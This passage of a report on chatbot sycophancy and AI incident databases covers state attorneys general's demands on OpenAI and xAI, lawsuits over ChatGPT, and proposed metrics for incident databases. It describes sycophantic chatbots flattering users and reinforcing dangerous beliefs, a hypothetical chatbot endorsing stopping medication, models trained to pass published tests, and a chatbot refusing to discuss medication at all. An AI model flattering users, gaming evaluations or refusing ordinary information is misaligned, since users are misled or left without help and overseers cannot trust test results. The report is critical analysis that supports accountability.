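The attorneys general asked for replies by email, so a company could have made a commitment without the public knowing. The reports of later investigations and lawsuits discussed below don't mention any company agreeing to the 16 changes.

xAI did meet a group of attorneys general, but about a different problem, the sexualised images that its chatbot Grok was making of real people. Mondaq's *35 State AGs Don't Grok XAI, Issue Letter Of Concern* reports that xAI described its efforts to prevent and remove such images. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general replied that it had to do more. New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Demands More Action from xAI* lists their requests, which included removing existing images and letting users of the social network X stop Grok from editing their photos. Anyone could see the images on X, which probably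 made it easier to demand specific changes. Private flattery rarely leaves evidence that an attorney general can point to.

*OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general* (Ghaffary and Larson, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI was cooperating with the investigation but wouldn't describe the information the states had requested. Florida, whose attorney general had signed the December letter, sued OpenAI the same month.

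On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Five of them (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the letter. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states allege that ChatGPT's agreeable design encourages trust and can reinforce dangerous beliefs. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, damages and some of OpenAI's profits. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

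The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), so OpenAI has reason to take them seriously. But the remedies Geo News lists don't include a public incident log. Even if the states win, the public could still know little about how often ChatGPT flatters people beyond the evidence that comes out in court.

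In its reply, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI pointed to parental controls, break reminders and safeguards suited to users' ages. It had also introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards, in August 2026. These measures may prevent some harm, but outsiders can't learn from them which faults OpenAI has found or whether it has fixed them. It is also unclear whether the letter influenced any of these measures.

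### Do databases change what companies do?

The AIID has tried to get companies to respond to its records. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and found that editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. Only five of these were official, proactive statements from a developer or deployer. Many of the others recorded reactions from victims, parents or lawmakers, or a company's answer to a journalist.

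No company appeared to have submitted any of the 163 directly to the database. Even the five official statements contained too little technical detail for another developer to learn from. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of launch. Microsoft promised to learn from the episode but didn't explain what it would do differently.

Richards and colleagues suggest that the response depends partly on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended users, but opened an investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that two cases are weak evidence. They also found that public anger could produce a response even when nobody knew who had made the AI system. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, parents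 organised meetings, the police investigated, and legislators promised new laws. People harmed by sycophancy usually have neither an organisation's power nor public anger to help them get a response.

Developers' own documents also differ from the database's contents. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected the risk sections of 64,116 model cards, documents in which developers describe a model and its limits, from the sharing site Hugging Face. About 85% of the sections had no real information about risks, mostly because developers had left the standard template unfilled. Rao and colleagues sorted the risks in the rest and compared them with risks identified by researchers and incidents from the AIID:

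| Type of risk | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Overreliance is the category closest to sycophancy, and developers hardly mentioned it. But it was also rare in the AIID, so even a developer who studied the database carefully might have concluded that it was a minor problem. The model cards date from July 2024, before the GPT-4o update, and many came from individuals sharing a model rather than companies running a chatbot. The gap is in what developers wrote down, so it doesn't show whether they had learned anything from the database.

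Allmendinger and colleagues looked at companies' warnings to investors before and after AI incidents. Only 23 of 1,901 incidents led to a revision that referred to the technology, product or harm involved. Alphabet, Meta and Snap disclosed little about the risks of overreliance on their chatbots. OpenAI wasn't in the study because it doesn't file these documents.

Some companies did change their products. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure. A database might still contribute by giving regulators or journalists evidence, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

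The evidence for publishing measurements is better. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, where injuries became less common once operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. In another study they cite, AI companies reduced differences in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those differences public. This kind of audit would work well for sycophancy, because a company can't easily dismiss a repeatable test of its own model as one user's bad experience.

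All this evidence can miss cases where a company reads a record and fixes its chatbot without saying so. A study of public statements would count such a record as having had no effect. To find out whether a database is having any effect, its operators have to track what happens after they publish each record.

### Measuring a database's performance

The time from the first report to an alert shows whether the database can warn people soon enough. It should be measured from when the report arrives, not when an editor opens it. The database should include faults still waiting for an alert. Otherwise, if it had issued alerts for five faults after 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 days, it could report a median of ten days even if another five had waited 60 days without one. It should also publish the number of alerts it later withdrew, because editors could issue alerts faster by skipping the checks.

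The share of records that companies have answered depends heavily on what counts as an answer. Richards and colleagues report that 5.8% of the incidents added since the AIID began tagging responses had a response. Since 97% of the tagged reports didn't meet the database's definition of a response, the true share must be much lower. A database should count separately how many companies acknowledged the record, explained the fault, claimed a fix, and supplied enough evidence for someone to check it. These counts should include only records the database sent to an identifiable company, because nobody can answer for an unknown developer.

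The best measure of improvement is how often a fault returns after the company claims to have fixed it. Suppose the chatbot that endorsed stopping medication in 60 of 200 conversations does so in 8 after the fix, but in 44 in the next version. The editor should record a recurrence and link it to the original flaw. Complaints alone might not reveal the recurrence, since people could have stopped reporting.

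The tester should keep some of the messages private. A company could train its model to handle the published ones perfectly without improving its responses to users who phrase the same wish differently. The tester should also check that the new version still gives useful information, because a chatbot that refused to discuss medication at all would also pass the test.

### Why raw counts punish openness

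Journalists and customers will want to know which company is worst, and the easiest answer is the one with the most records. Suppose two companies have the same number of users:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 50 million |
| Serious faults in a year | 20 | 40 |
| Share of faults that become public | 75% | 10% |
| Public records | 15 | 4 |

Company A has half as many faults as Company B but nearly four times as many records, because it has a prominent report button and publishes what it finds. Dividing by the number of users wouldn't correct this, since both companies have 50 million. Company A could improve its ranking by removing the button. If Company B became as open as Company A, its number of records would rise from 4 to 30, and a newspaper might wrongly report that its chatbot had become more than seven times as dangerous.

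The complaint statistics that the attorneys general requested could mislead in the same way. A company that makes it easy to complain about sycophancy will receive more complaints than one that hides the form, and the resulting bad press could give its executives a reason to make complaining harder.

Editors can reduce this penalty by listing faults that companies disclosed separately from those that outsiders found, and by showing whether the company fixed each fault and whether it came back. To compare the chatbots, they should give both the same tests, because even if Company B hides its users' complaints, that won't change how its chatbot answers a tester who wants to stop taking her medication.
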